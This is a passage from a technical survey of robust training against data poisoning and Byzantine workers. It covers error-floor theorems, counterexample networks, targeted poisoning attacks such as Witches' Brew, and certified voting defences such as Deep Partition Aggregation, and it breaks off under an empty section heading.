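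The next experiments had four dishonest workers and combined uneven data with a batch size of 1. The attackers used wrong labels, reversed gradients or a small shift hidden in the noise. Further runs used the same attacks on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and a batch size of 4. Momentum helped in every case but did not close the gap to the honest average. These experiments support the predicted direction of each effect. A separate test examined the formula more directly, using a one-parameter problem and worst-case rules with κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The final error rose with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² for which training worked.

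### Poisoned data and false messages

Attackers who can only poison data are weaker than those the Byzantine model allows. For losses that satisfy the PL condition, with B = 0, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a defence designed for these weaker attackers could improve on the error floor of a Byzantine defence by at most a constant factor.

Their lower bound uses the same ambiguity as the example with 17 workers, where the attackers only need to change their own data. Any algorithm must then have an excess loss of at least order

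(b/n)G²/μ

in one of the two cases. In the other direction, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that momentum with the trimmed mean achieves this order against arbitrary messages, provided the share of Byzantine workers stays clearly below one half. The number of steps also matches the lower bound if L/μ is at most a constant. Otherwise the noise-dependent part of their upper bound is larger by a factor of L/μ, which they suspect is unavoidable for PL losses.

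The upper and lower bounds differ by a large constant factor. For 4 dishonest workers out of 17, the lower bound is about 0.08G²/μ and the upper bound about 17G²/μ, a ratio of roughly 225. A defence tailored to poisoned data could therefore still be considerably better in practice.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider honest workers whose own datasets are partly corrupted. Suppose each worker has a fixed set of m examples, of which an attacker has changed p, and b workers are fully dishonest as well. The best achievable excess loss is then of order

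(b/n)G²/μ + (p/m)σ²/μ.

To reach it, each worker takes a trimmed mean of its own examples' gradients, and the server takes a trimmed mean of the results. The second term does not shrink with more steps, even if all workers have the same data, because each step reuses the same corrupted examples. With one worker and b = 0, this is the ordinary problem of training on a poisoned dataset.

The formula also shows how an attacker should spread a fixed amount of corruption. Corrupting 10% of the workers completely causes an error of about 0.1G²/μ, while corrupting 10% of every worker's data causes an error of about 0.1σ²/μ. Corrupting whole workers is therefore more damaging when data differ more between workers than within a single worker's dataset. Farhadkhani and colleagues expect this to be common in federated learning, where workers' data often differ widely.

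Their comparison covers only attacks that raise the average loss. They leave open whether false messages give an attacker more power than poisoned data when the aim is to cause errors on particular kinds of input.

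## Networks with a small clean gradient and high test error

A robust training theorem leads to low test error only if four conditions hold. The gradient must be small on the clean training examples. It must also be small for F, the average loss over the clean distribution. F itself must be low, and the model must misclassify few fresh inputs. Each condition can hold while the next one fails. In one simple case, a neural network meets a second-order guarantee exactly, yet gives the same output for every input.

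### The network with all weights zero

Take a network with two hidden layers, whose output for an input x is

W₃φ(W₂φ(W₁x)).

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are weight matrices, and φ is a smooth function, such as tanh, that acts on each coordinate separately and satisfies φ(0) = 0. The network has no biases (constants added before φ). If all the weights are zero, the output is zero for every x.

Near this point φ(u) is close to a multiple of u, so the output is roughly a product of three weight matrices, and weights of size t give an output of order t³. The squared loss on an example with target y is

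½‖output − y‖² = ½‖y‖² − y·output + ½‖output‖².

The last two terms are of order t³ and t⁶. The gradient and Hessian at the origin depend only on terms of order t and t², so both are exactly zero.

The calculation holds for every example, whatever its label. Clean and planted examples all have zero gradients, so Sever's filter removes nothing. Robust estimates of the Hessian don't help either, because the loss here falls only at third order, whereas in matrix sensing the Hessian at the origin showed a direction in which the loss falls. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every input the same output is wrong 90% of the time.

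*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) studies this point for linear networks, where φ(u) = u, and shows that under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared loss is a global minimum. With one hidden layer, every other stationary point has a direction of negative curvature, so the landscape is benign. With two or more hidden layers, the landscape is not benign because the origin is a stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. (The published proof sets all layers except the last to zero. With two hidden layers, the last must also be zero, since ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² has curvature −1 in one direction at w₁ = w₂ = 0, w₃ = 1.) Kawaguchi extends the results to ReLU networks by assuming that paths through the network switch on at random, independently of the inputs and weights. The tanh calculation doesn't need this assumption.

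The flat region around the origin grows with depth. Suppose a linear network has one neuron per layer, x = y = 1, and every weight equals t. With three layers of weights, the gradient norm stays below 0.1 and the curvature above −0.1 for t up to 0.05. With ten layers, both bounds hold for t up to 0.57. At t = 0.57, the network outputs 0.004, while the target is 1.

Training normally starts from random weights and moves away from the origin, but corruption can keep it near the origin. In the example with three weights, the gradient at distance r from the origin is at most about r²/√3, so a Δ-inexact gradient oracle may return 0 anywhere within about 1.3√Δ of the origin. For Δ = 0.01, this distance is 0.13, compared with 0.01 at the top of the hump in the W-shaped function.

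An attacker can also use planted targets to draw training towards the origin, as with the W-shaped function. If 1% of the examples have target −99 and the rest have target 1, the average target is 0, and gradient descent started from three equal weights shrinks them all towards zero. The gradients of the planted examples shrink too, so Sever returns a point near the origin, where the clean loss is close to ½.

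Adding biases to the network doesn't remove the problem. If the output bias equals the average target and all other parameters are zero, the gradient is still zero and the Hessian still has no negative eigenvalue. With these parameters, the network predicts the average target for every input.

ReLU networks can also have bad local minima. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) considers networks with one hidden layer, trained with the hinge loss. For every linearly separable dataset, it constructs a local minimum with a loss of at least ½. At least half of the examples activate no neuron, so the network outputs 0 for them and they have no gradient. The network classifies the rest with enough margin that their loss is zero, so their gradient is zero too.

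Comparing losses can rule out the zero network. Gradient descent with exact gradients and very small steps never raises the loss, so a run that starts with a lower loss than the zero network's cannot end at the zero network. *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (2019) uses this argument for a linear model with rescaled weights. Under corruption the loss can rise slightly, but a robust estimate of the average loss, a single number, can still show whether the trained model beats a constant prediction.

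### Bounds that hold before training starts

A stationarity theorem is vacuous if the initial weights w₀ already satisfy its conclusion. This happens when the error floor exceeds ‖∇F(w₀)‖, because an algorithm that returns w₀ without training then meets the same bound.

The simplified argument for Sever gave a floor of about 4.5σ√ε. The bound is therefore vacuous once ε exceeds about

(‖∇F(w₀)‖/(4.5σ))².

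If the initial gradient norm equals the spread σ, this is about 5%. If σ is ten times the initial gradient norm, it is about 0.05%, or one example in 2,000. Here σ is the largest spread anywhere in the domain, not just at w₀.

The earlier linear regression example shows how close the clean gradient norm and the floor can be. At a distance of 10 from the solution, where the spread is about 14, the clean gradient has norm 10. For ε = 0.01, the floor is about 6.4, so the theorem guarantees only a little progress. At ε = 0.025, the floor is about 10 and the bound is vacuous. Repeating Sever on smaller domains avoids this problem for regression, but only because the loss is strongly convex.

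*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the norm of the gradient over the full training set while real networks trained. With good optimizers, the norm fell for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT, hardly fell for the language model GPT-2, and rose for an image classifier on ImageNet, although all of these models kept improving. If the norm is higher after training than before, the untrained network also satisfies any upper bound that the trained network satisfies, so such a bound can't distinguish the two, however small its floor is.

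Networks that compute the same function can also have different gradient norms. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a fixed size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the gradient with respect to those weights by 1,000. Scaling up these weights can therefore make their gradient arbitrarily small, even in a random network.

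Weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights, prevents this. But *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) shows that the penalised loss has no stationary point where the weights before a normalization layer are nonzero. Scaling those weights by the same positive factor doesn't change the original loss, so its gradient has no component along them. The penalty's gradient does, so the two gradients can't cancel. Practical normalization layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which allows stationary points, but only where the curvature is extremely high.

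### From the training sample to the whole distribution

Sever's theorem assumes that the average gradient of the good examples is close to ∇F(w) at every w in the domain. Results on uniform convergence of gradients give conditions under which this is true.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, consider N clean examples and d parameters in a bounded region. If the per-example gradients are sub-Gaussian and the Hessians satisfy similar conditions, the gap between the sample gradient and ∇F(w) is at most of order

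√(d log N / N)

at every w at once. The Hessians converge at the same rate. For d = 1,000, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, reaching the accuracy σ√ε that Sever needs takes about 1.4 million examples, ignoring constants. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training images, the expression is about 15, which gives no useful information.

Mei and colleagues assume that F is strongly Morse, meaning that at every stationary point all eigenvalues of the Hessian are bounded away from zero. They prove that, with enough data, each stationary point of F then matches exactly one stationary point of the sample loss, with minima matching minima and saddles matching saddles. For a mixture of two Gaussians, for example, the sample loss has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the two components. The zero-weight network violates the Morse condition because all eigenvalues of the Hessian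 there are zero.

Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, replace the number of parameters in the bound with a measure of how large the weights and inputs are, so their bounds can be useful even if d exceeds N. They also prove that no dimension-free bound holds in the worst case for a single ReLU neuron, though one can hold if few inputs lie near the point where the neuron switches on. *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (2021) extends the approach to losses that compare pairs of examples.

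Uniform convergence connects the sample gradient to ∇F, but not to the value of F. For that, Foster and colleagues assume gradient domination, which means that for some constant c and some power a between 1 and 2,

F(w) − F* ≤ c‖∇F(w)‖ᵃ for all w.

The PL condition is the case a = 2. Only the clean objective F has to satisfy the inequality, so planted examples cannot affect whether it holds. For a = 1, a clean gradient of order σ√ε gives a weaker bound on the excess loss, of order cσ√ε.

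One nonconvex model that satisfies it is a single sigmoid neuron trained with the loss (g(w·x) − y)², where g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and the label y is 1 with probability g(w*·x). The gradient's component along w − w* is

∇F(w)·(w − w*) = average of 2(g(w·x) − g(w*·x)) g′(w·x) (w·x − w*·x).

Since g is increasing, the first and last factors always have the same sign. If the slope of g lies between s and S over the relevant range, the right-hand side is at least 2s/S times the average of (g(w·x) − g(w*·x))², which is exactly the excess loss. Therefore

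F(w) − F* ≤ (S/2s) ‖∇F(w)‖ ‖w − w*‖.

The factor S/2s is about 0.6 if w·x and w*·x always lie between −1 and 1, about 19 if between −5 and 5, and about 2,750 if between −10 and 10. Because the loss never exceeds 1, the inequality is useful only while the neuron's predictions stay away from 0 and 1, but classification usually requires confident predictions.

Even a small excess loss doesn't guarantee few errors. Suppose w*·x is always 0.2 or −0.2, so the more likely label has probability 0.55. The opposite weights, −w*, shift every predicted probability by 0.1, so their excess loss is only 0.01. Yet they predict the less likely label for every input and are wrong 55% of the time, compared with 45% for w*.

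### Perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy

Large networks can fit their training data completely, which makes the sample gradient a poor estimate of ∇F. If each example's loss f is nonnegative and L-smooth, then ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf, because a gradient step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L) and the loss can't fall below zero. A network that fits every example almost perfectly therefore has tiny gradients on all of them, including any planted examples it has memorised. Sever's scores are then close to zero, and its filter removes nothing.

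In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed how much two perfect fits to the same data can differ. They made several copies of each training image, blacked out a random subset of pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network from random weights until it fitted these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels.

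On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy whether it started from random weights or from weights that had fitted random labels. With plain stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy was 84.8% in the first case and 56.0% in the second. Across four datasets and four network designs, the largest loss of test accuracy was about 40 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also tested three standard additions to plain training: momentum, weight decay (ℓ₂ regularization) and data augmentation (training on cropped and flipped copies of the images). The table shows the test accuracy of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was above 99.99% in every case.

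| Training method | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With ℓ₂ regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and ℓ₂ regularization | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Any one of the additions recovered most of the lost test accuracy, and with any two, the starting point made almost no difference. The experiment shows that networks that fit the training data perfectly can still differ greatly in test accuracy, depending on the starting point and the training recipe. It doesn't show that well-regularized training ends at bad minima.

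The second stage of training contained no corrupted data. For that stage, a theorem about corrupted examples would have ε = 0 and a floor of zero. It would still not rule out the network with 56% test accuracy, because that network fits the clean sample as well as the better network does. Someone who supplies the starting weights can therefore do damage that no bound based on ε covers.

### Poisoned data, false messages and unseen examples

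In distributed training, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that poisoned data and Byzantine messages raise the achievable loss by amounts of the same order. Their honest workers draw fresh examples at every step, so there is no gap between training and test data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study workers with fixed datasets and find that Byzantine messages can widen the gap between training loss and F more than poisoned data can.

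They measure this with uniform stability. An algorithm is s-uniformly stable if changing one example in the honest workers' data changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most s in expectation. The expected gap between F and the honest workers' training loss is then also at most s, because a model that hardly depends on any single training example has about the same expected loss on that example as on a new one.

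Suppose each of the n − b honest workers has m examples, the losses are convex and smooth with gradients no longer than C, and training takes T steps of size η. With no dishonest workers, the standard bound on s is 2ηC²T/(nm). The bounds for dishonest workers use the aggregation rule SMEA, which averages the n − b gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Apart from a factor of order ηC²T, Boudou and colleagues find that corruption adds the following to s:

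- exactly order b/(n − b), if b workers have poisoned data;
- at least order √(b/(n − 2b)), if b workers are Byzantine and b is at least n/3.

For n = 15 and b = 7, these are 0.875 and 2.65. With 1,000 examples per worker, the corresponding term for the eight honest workers alone is 1/8,000. More data from honest workers shrinks that term but leaves the other two unchanged.

The proof for Byzantine workers uses the one-parameter loss f(w; z) = zw, whose gradient is z. Four honest workers hold only the value 1, four hold only −1, and seven Byzantine workers send about 2.51. SMEA averages the eight messages with the smallest variance, which are the seven false ones and a single honest 1. The result is about 2.32, although no honest gradient exceeds 1. If one honest example changes from 1 to 0, the Byzantine workers see the altered message and switch to an enormous number. SMEA then discards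 their messages and averages the honest ones, so w moves in the opposite direction.

Poisoned workers can't do this, because they have to choose their data before training starts and their gradients can't exceed the limit C. With constants included, the difference is modest for n = 15 and b = 7. The attack makes s at least 2.32ηC²T, while the upper bound for poisoned data is 1.75ηC²T plus a term that shrinks as m grows. The ratio grows as b approaches n/2 in larger groups of workers.

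A less stable algorithm doesn't necessarily have a larger gap between training and test loss, because stability gives only an upper bound on the gap. Boudou and colleagues therefore construct a case where each worker has one example and the gap equals s divided by 4(n − b), or s/32 here. There, Byzantine workers cause a larger gap than any poisoned data could. For b below n/3, it isn't known whether the two kinds of attack differ by more than a constant factor. In simulations of the same construction with 15 workers, Byzantine attacks were clearly worse for every b from 1 to 7.

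The main theorems require convex losses. For nonconvex losses, an appendix gives only upper bounds, and these apply only to stochastic gradient descent with step sizes that shrink like 1/t. The bound is larger for Byzantine workers than for poisoned data, but without matching lower bounds this doesn't prove that Byzantine workers do more damage. The bounds can also be vacuous. With n = 15, b = 7 and all the constants in the theorem equal to 1, the bound for poisoned data after two passes is about 3.7, although no loss can exceed 1.

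### Whether the success of ordinary training carries over

For nonconvex losses, ordinary training on clean data usually guarantees nothing stronger than a small gradient, yet it regularly produces accurate networks. One can therefore object that the zero-weight network and the other counterexamples describe failures that hardly ever happen. Some theory supports this objection. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* describes a case where a small ReLU network is likely to get stuck in a bad local minimum but a sufficiently large one is likely to reach a global minimum. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) concludes that, for certain shallow networks, gradient descent from a single random start avoids all bad local minima with high probability.

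However, this success doesn't come from reaching stationary points. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that a network's weights can still move a long way through flat regions when its loss levels off. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks using full-batch gradient descent with step size η. The largest curvature of the loss settled just above 2/η, and the loss went up and down over short periods but fell over long ones.

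The one-step bound behind robust gradient descent uses a step size η of 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature, so the curvature must be at most 1/η. In the training Cohen and colleagues observed, the curvature was twice that limit, even without an adversary. Much smaller steps could bring the curvature within the limit, but the theorem would then apply to a different and slower way of training.

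Ordinary training therefore probably succeeds because of the random start, the size of the network, the data and the training recipe. An adversary can interfere with some of these. It can also choose gradient errors that point towards a bad solution at every step, as at the top of the W-shaped function's hump, which accidental errors are unlikely to do.

Interference is easiest when the clean training data leaves some directions undetermined. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and the second feature is 0 in every clean training example. The clean sample gradient along w₂ is always zero. If gradient errors push w₂ by 0.01 at each step of size 1, it reaches 10 after 1,000 steps. The training loss can still be zero, but the prediction for a new input whose second feature is 1 is wrong by 10. A filter could detect these planted gradients only if it used the fact that the clean ones don't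 vary along w₂.

Regularization limits the drift. With weight decay λ, w₂ stops growing at 0.01/λ. This limit is 20 for λ = 0.0005, the value Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 1 for λ = 0.01. The same mechanism may help explain why regularization repaired most of the damage in their experiments.

Good and bad solutions can also be about equally far from the initial weights. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between its initial and final weights, relative to the size of the final weights. The ratio was 0.95 with correct labels and 0.87 with random ones. Limiting how far the weights move would therefore not exclude the bad solutions. A proof that the training loss falls would not exclude them either, because both solutions fit their training data perfectly.

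Experiments with attackers are more encouraging. SafeguardSGD lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any of the attacks tested, which shows that robust training of a real network can work. But the attacks were designed to disrupt training, not to steer it towards a solution with low training loss and high test error, so the experiments don't show whether an adversary can choose among solutions that fit the data equally well.

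A finished model's average error is easier to check than to predict. Suppose someone collects 10,000 new labelled examples after training, and an attacker replaces at most 1% of them. The measured error then differs from the error on the original 10,000 by at most one percentage point. If the measured error is 8%, the clean test error is at most 9%, plus or minus a few tenths of a point for sampling. This check requires no gradient bound and works for a loss of any shape, but errors confined to a few chosen inputs would barely affect the result.

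## Targeted poisoning of individual predictions

An attacker who wants a bank's model to approve one particular loan doesn't care about the model's average error. Bounds on the clean gradient, clean loss and test error all concern averages, so they don't rule out this kind of targeted poisoning. Some methods have guarantees for individual predictions, but these usually tolerate much less corruption.

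### How an average hides a small group

Suppose a group of inputs has total probability p under the clean distribution, and each input has a gradient of norm at most C. The group then contributes at most pC to the clean gradient. For p = 0.001 and C = 10, this is at most 0.01, a tenth of the error floor, which is 0.1 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring the constant.

A model can therefore get the whole group wrong and still satisfy the bound. Let w be an exact stationary point of the objective in which every label in the group is reversed. Restoring the correct labels changes the gradient by at most 2pC, so the clean gradient at w has norm at most 0.02. A bound on the clean loss can also permit these errors. Since a misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, an average loss of 0.005 allows errors on 0.7% of inputs, seven times the size of the group.

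If the group is small enough, no algorithm can protect it using the data alone. Suppose the group makes up at most a fraction ε of the data, and its members either all have label 1 or all have label 0. In both cases the adversary replaces all the group's examples with ordinary examples from outside it, so the algorithm receives the same data. For each input in the group, the algorithm must therefore be wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. By flipping half of the group's labels instead, the adversary can do the same to a group of almost 2ε, which is nearly 2% of the data when the corruption is 1%.

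Only outside knowledge can help, such as a trusted set of examples or reason to believe the group follows the same rule as everyone else. A result below on linear classifiers shows that even a shared rule may not be enough.

### Attacks on single images

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) showed that targeted poisoning works on full-sized image classifiers trained from scratch. The attacker slightly alters a small share of the training images and leaves the labels correct, so a person checking the data would notice little. The alterations make the images' training gradients point in roughly the same direction as the gradient that would teach the network to mislabel the target image, so ordinary training on them teaches the network that error.

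On CIFAR-10, altering 500 training images (1%) made a ResNet-18 give the target image the attacker's chosen label in 90% of trials. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. On a standard benchmark with a limit of 8, the attack succeeded 45% of the time, while the earlier attacks in the comparison succeeded at most 4% of the time. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the more than one million training images with a limit of 8 succeeded in about 80% of trials. Geiping and colleagues describe validation accuracy as unaffected. A single target in a test set of 10,000 images changes the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

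The attack also has a convergence guarantee. If the training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient and the steps are small enough, the gradient of the attacker's loss goes to zero. This only guarantees a stationary point, so it doesn't prove that the network ends up mislabelling the target.

Outlier filters did little better than random removal, because the altered images were distributed much like clean ones. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of each example, reduced the attack's success. But lowering the success rate below 15% reduced validation accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

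The success rate of a targeted attack varies widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on 100 images of planes, trying all nine wrong labels for each. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate was 79%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for about 59% of the image-label pairs, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

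Much of the difference depends on how consistently networks classify the image during clean training. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each test image by how often it was classified correctly, across all networks and all passes through the data. For each class, they then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images. For planes, the attack succeeded on 47% of the high-scoring images and 94% of the low-scoring ones. The low-scoring group includes images that clean networks already get wrong, which exaggerates the contrast. A separate test used only lower-scoring planes that the finished network classified correctly with over 98% confidence. The attack still succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 47% for high-scoring planes. The final network's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable an image is.

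With smaller budgets, the attack still worked on many images. For dogs, one of the easier classes to attack, the success rates were:

| Share of training data poisoned | High-scoring images | Low-scoring images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

The last row corresponds to only 50 altered images. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the score did not reliably predict which images were vulnerable. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

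These attackers know the training set, the architecture and the training method. The attack is weaker when they know less. When Geiping and colleagues uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models they could not inspect, the attacker's label became the top prediction in one run out of five.

### Certifying a prediction by vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a defence that can certify a single prediction against any attack up to a certain size. The method, DPA for short, has three steps:

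1. Divide the training data into k separate parts, using a rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same part always gives the same model.
3. For each new input, return the label that gets the most votes.

Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 150 models vote for one label and 60 for the runner-up. Each corrupted model can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction is certain to survive 44 insertions or deletions, because the winner still leads by at least 106 to 104. A 45th can produce a tie at 105, and the result then depends on how ties are broken. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the certificate covers 22 altered examples.

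The argument requires no assumptions about the loss, the gradients or the data distribution, so it applies to neural networks without the conditions that gradient bounds need. It also holds when an attacker has already poisoned the data. If the received dataset is within 44 changes of the clean one, the clean data would have given the same prediction.

The method loses accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs. The certified size is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The training times are totals for one graphics processor, though the models can be trained in parallel.

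| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified size | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
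| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

On MNIST, a model trained on about 20 digits is right half the time, and a vote among 3,000 such models is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small samples, so although using more parts raises the largest possible certificate (k/2 for k parts), the individual models become so weak that few votes are lopsided enough to benefit.

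The results are much better if an attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn features from the full set of images and only the labels have to be divided. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version had an accuracy of 89.0% and a certified size of 392 changed labels.

### Counts of examples and fractions of data

A gradient bound like Sever's limits an average when a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, while DPA's certificate covers a single prediction against a fixed number of changed examples. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 means 500 altered images. DPA's certified size of 9 covers four altered images, or 0.008% of the data. With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 12 altered images, while the attacks above used 50 to 500. DPA might still resist those attacks, but its certificate doesn't prove it. On MNIST, the certified size of 509 corresponds to about 0.4%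 of the data.

The two kinds of guarantee also count test inputs differently. Certified accuracy assumes the attacker can use the full budget against each input separately, with a different poisoned dataset each time. In practice, an attacker who poisons one dataset has to use it against every target. Suppose three models vote on three inputs, and a different pair of models is right about each. Corrupting one model can flip any one of the predictions, so DPA certifies none of them against a single change, even though no single corrupted model can flip all three. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a certificate for groups of inputs under a shared budget, and extends the approach to generated text by treating the prediction of each next word or word fragment as a classification.

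Other work has tried to get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, following a fixed pattern that limits how many votes one change can affect. DPA assumes the worst case, that a single poisoned example is always enough to flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses the models' internals to determine how many changed labels each can withstand. If every model in the 150-to-60 example could withstand one changed label, the vote would survive 89 changed labels instead of 44.

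There may be little room for improvement, however. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict an input correctly, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/m poisoned ones. DPA with that learner would then be optimal up to a constant factor. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if a usable classifier needs 1,000 of them, the limit is on the order of 50 poisoned images. A substantially larger certificate would require a learner that needs less data.

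*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the voting argument outside image classification, to networks of linked items, where the examples are not independent. The argument requires only that the data be divided so that each link or label an attacker might change belongs to one part.

Some certificates don't use voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes limits on how far poisoning can change the result of training. These limits are always valid but may be looser than necessary. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact certificates for standard training by writing the whole training run as a mixed-integer program, but solving such programs is NP-hard in general. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives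 certificates from the noise in differentially private training and improves on earlier certificates of that kind.

### How error grows with the budget

DPA's certificates depend on votes that are known only after the models are trained. Learning theorists study what an algorithm can guarantee in advance. In instance-targeted poisoning, an adversary sees the training data and the test input, then replaces up to a fraction ε of the training data. The error is the probability that the adversary can force a mistake on a random test input.

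Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that any class of classifiers that is learnable from clean data stays learnable under this attack if the number of replaced examples grows more slowly than the dataset. Their method again takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. With a million examples, of which the adversary can replace 100, it trains 10,000 models on 100 examples each, so the adversary can corrupt at most 1% of the models. As the dataset grows, each model gets more data and the corrupted share of models shrinks, so the error goes to zero.

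If the adversary can replace a fixed fraction of the data, however small, this is no longer possible. Gao and colleagues show this with inputs spread evenly over two circles of radius 1, one at height 1 with label 1 and the other at height −1 with label −1. A horizontal plane through the origin separates them. To attack an input on the upper circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. A plane through the origin, tilted by about 45 degrees to cut off just these two arcs, fits the altered data perfectly, so a learner that fits this data gets the target wrong. For ε = 0.01, an arc of 2.4 degrees on each circle is short enough. Every input is equally vulnerable, so the error is close to 100%, even though the attack changes less than 1% of the labels and the whole dataset follows one simple rule.

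Gao and colleagues also attacked several kinds of model on real data. The more accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. Regularization, which can repair the damage from bad starting weights, did not help here.

The two-circles result applies only to algorithms whose error on clean data goes to zero as the dataset grows. Such an algorithm must eventually respond to a short arc of unusual labels, because the arc might be real. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by not requiring the error to go to zero. It assumes that some classifier in the class fits the clean data perfectly, and its method trains each voting model on only about 1/(7ε) examples. For ε = 0.01 that is about 14 examples, so most models' training sets include nothing from the altered arcs.

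The best achievable error is provably of order εV, where V is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers through the origin, it equals the number of input features.

To see where the rate comes from, take 100,000 examples and ε = 0.001. The method trains 700 models on about 143 examples each. The adversary can corrupt at most 100 examples, and therefore at most 100 models, so the vote can fail only if at least 250 models would have been wrong without the attack. If each model is wrong on a share V/143 of inputs, at least 250 models can be wrong on at most 700/250 times that share. The final error is therefore at most about 20εV, or 20% for V = 10. More data doesn't lower this bound, because the number of examples the adversary can corrupt grows with the dataset.

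The dependence on V is unavoidable because the adversary knows the target. Suppose 20 kinds of input each have a probability just under ε = 0.01, and their labels are unrelated. The adversary can erase all the training examples of whichever kind is about to be tested, so the learner has to guess on all 20 kinds, and its error is about 10%. An adversary who had to choose before seeing the test input could erase only one kind, causing an error of about 0.5%.

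The VC dimension of a large network is at least on the order of its number of parameters. With a million parameters, εV exceeds 1 unless ε is below one in a million. The εV bound is for the worst possible distribution, though, and DPA's results on MNIST show that real data can be much easier to protect.

The guarantee weakens further if even the best classifier in the class makes errors on clean data. Hanneke and colleagues achieve an error of order OPT + εV, where OPT is the best classifier's error. They also show that every deterministic algorithm can have an error of at least about 2·OPT. For example, suppose a single input is sometimes labeled 0 and sometimes 1. As the share of 1s rises, the algorithm's prediction must switch from 0 to 1 at some point. Near that point, replacing a small number of training examples can push the prediction either way, so an adversary who sees the test label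 can make the prediction wrong nearly every time, while the best fixed answer would be wrong at most half the time. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies the role of randomness in this setting, which Hanneke and colleagues had left open.

### Certifying that a prediction is correct

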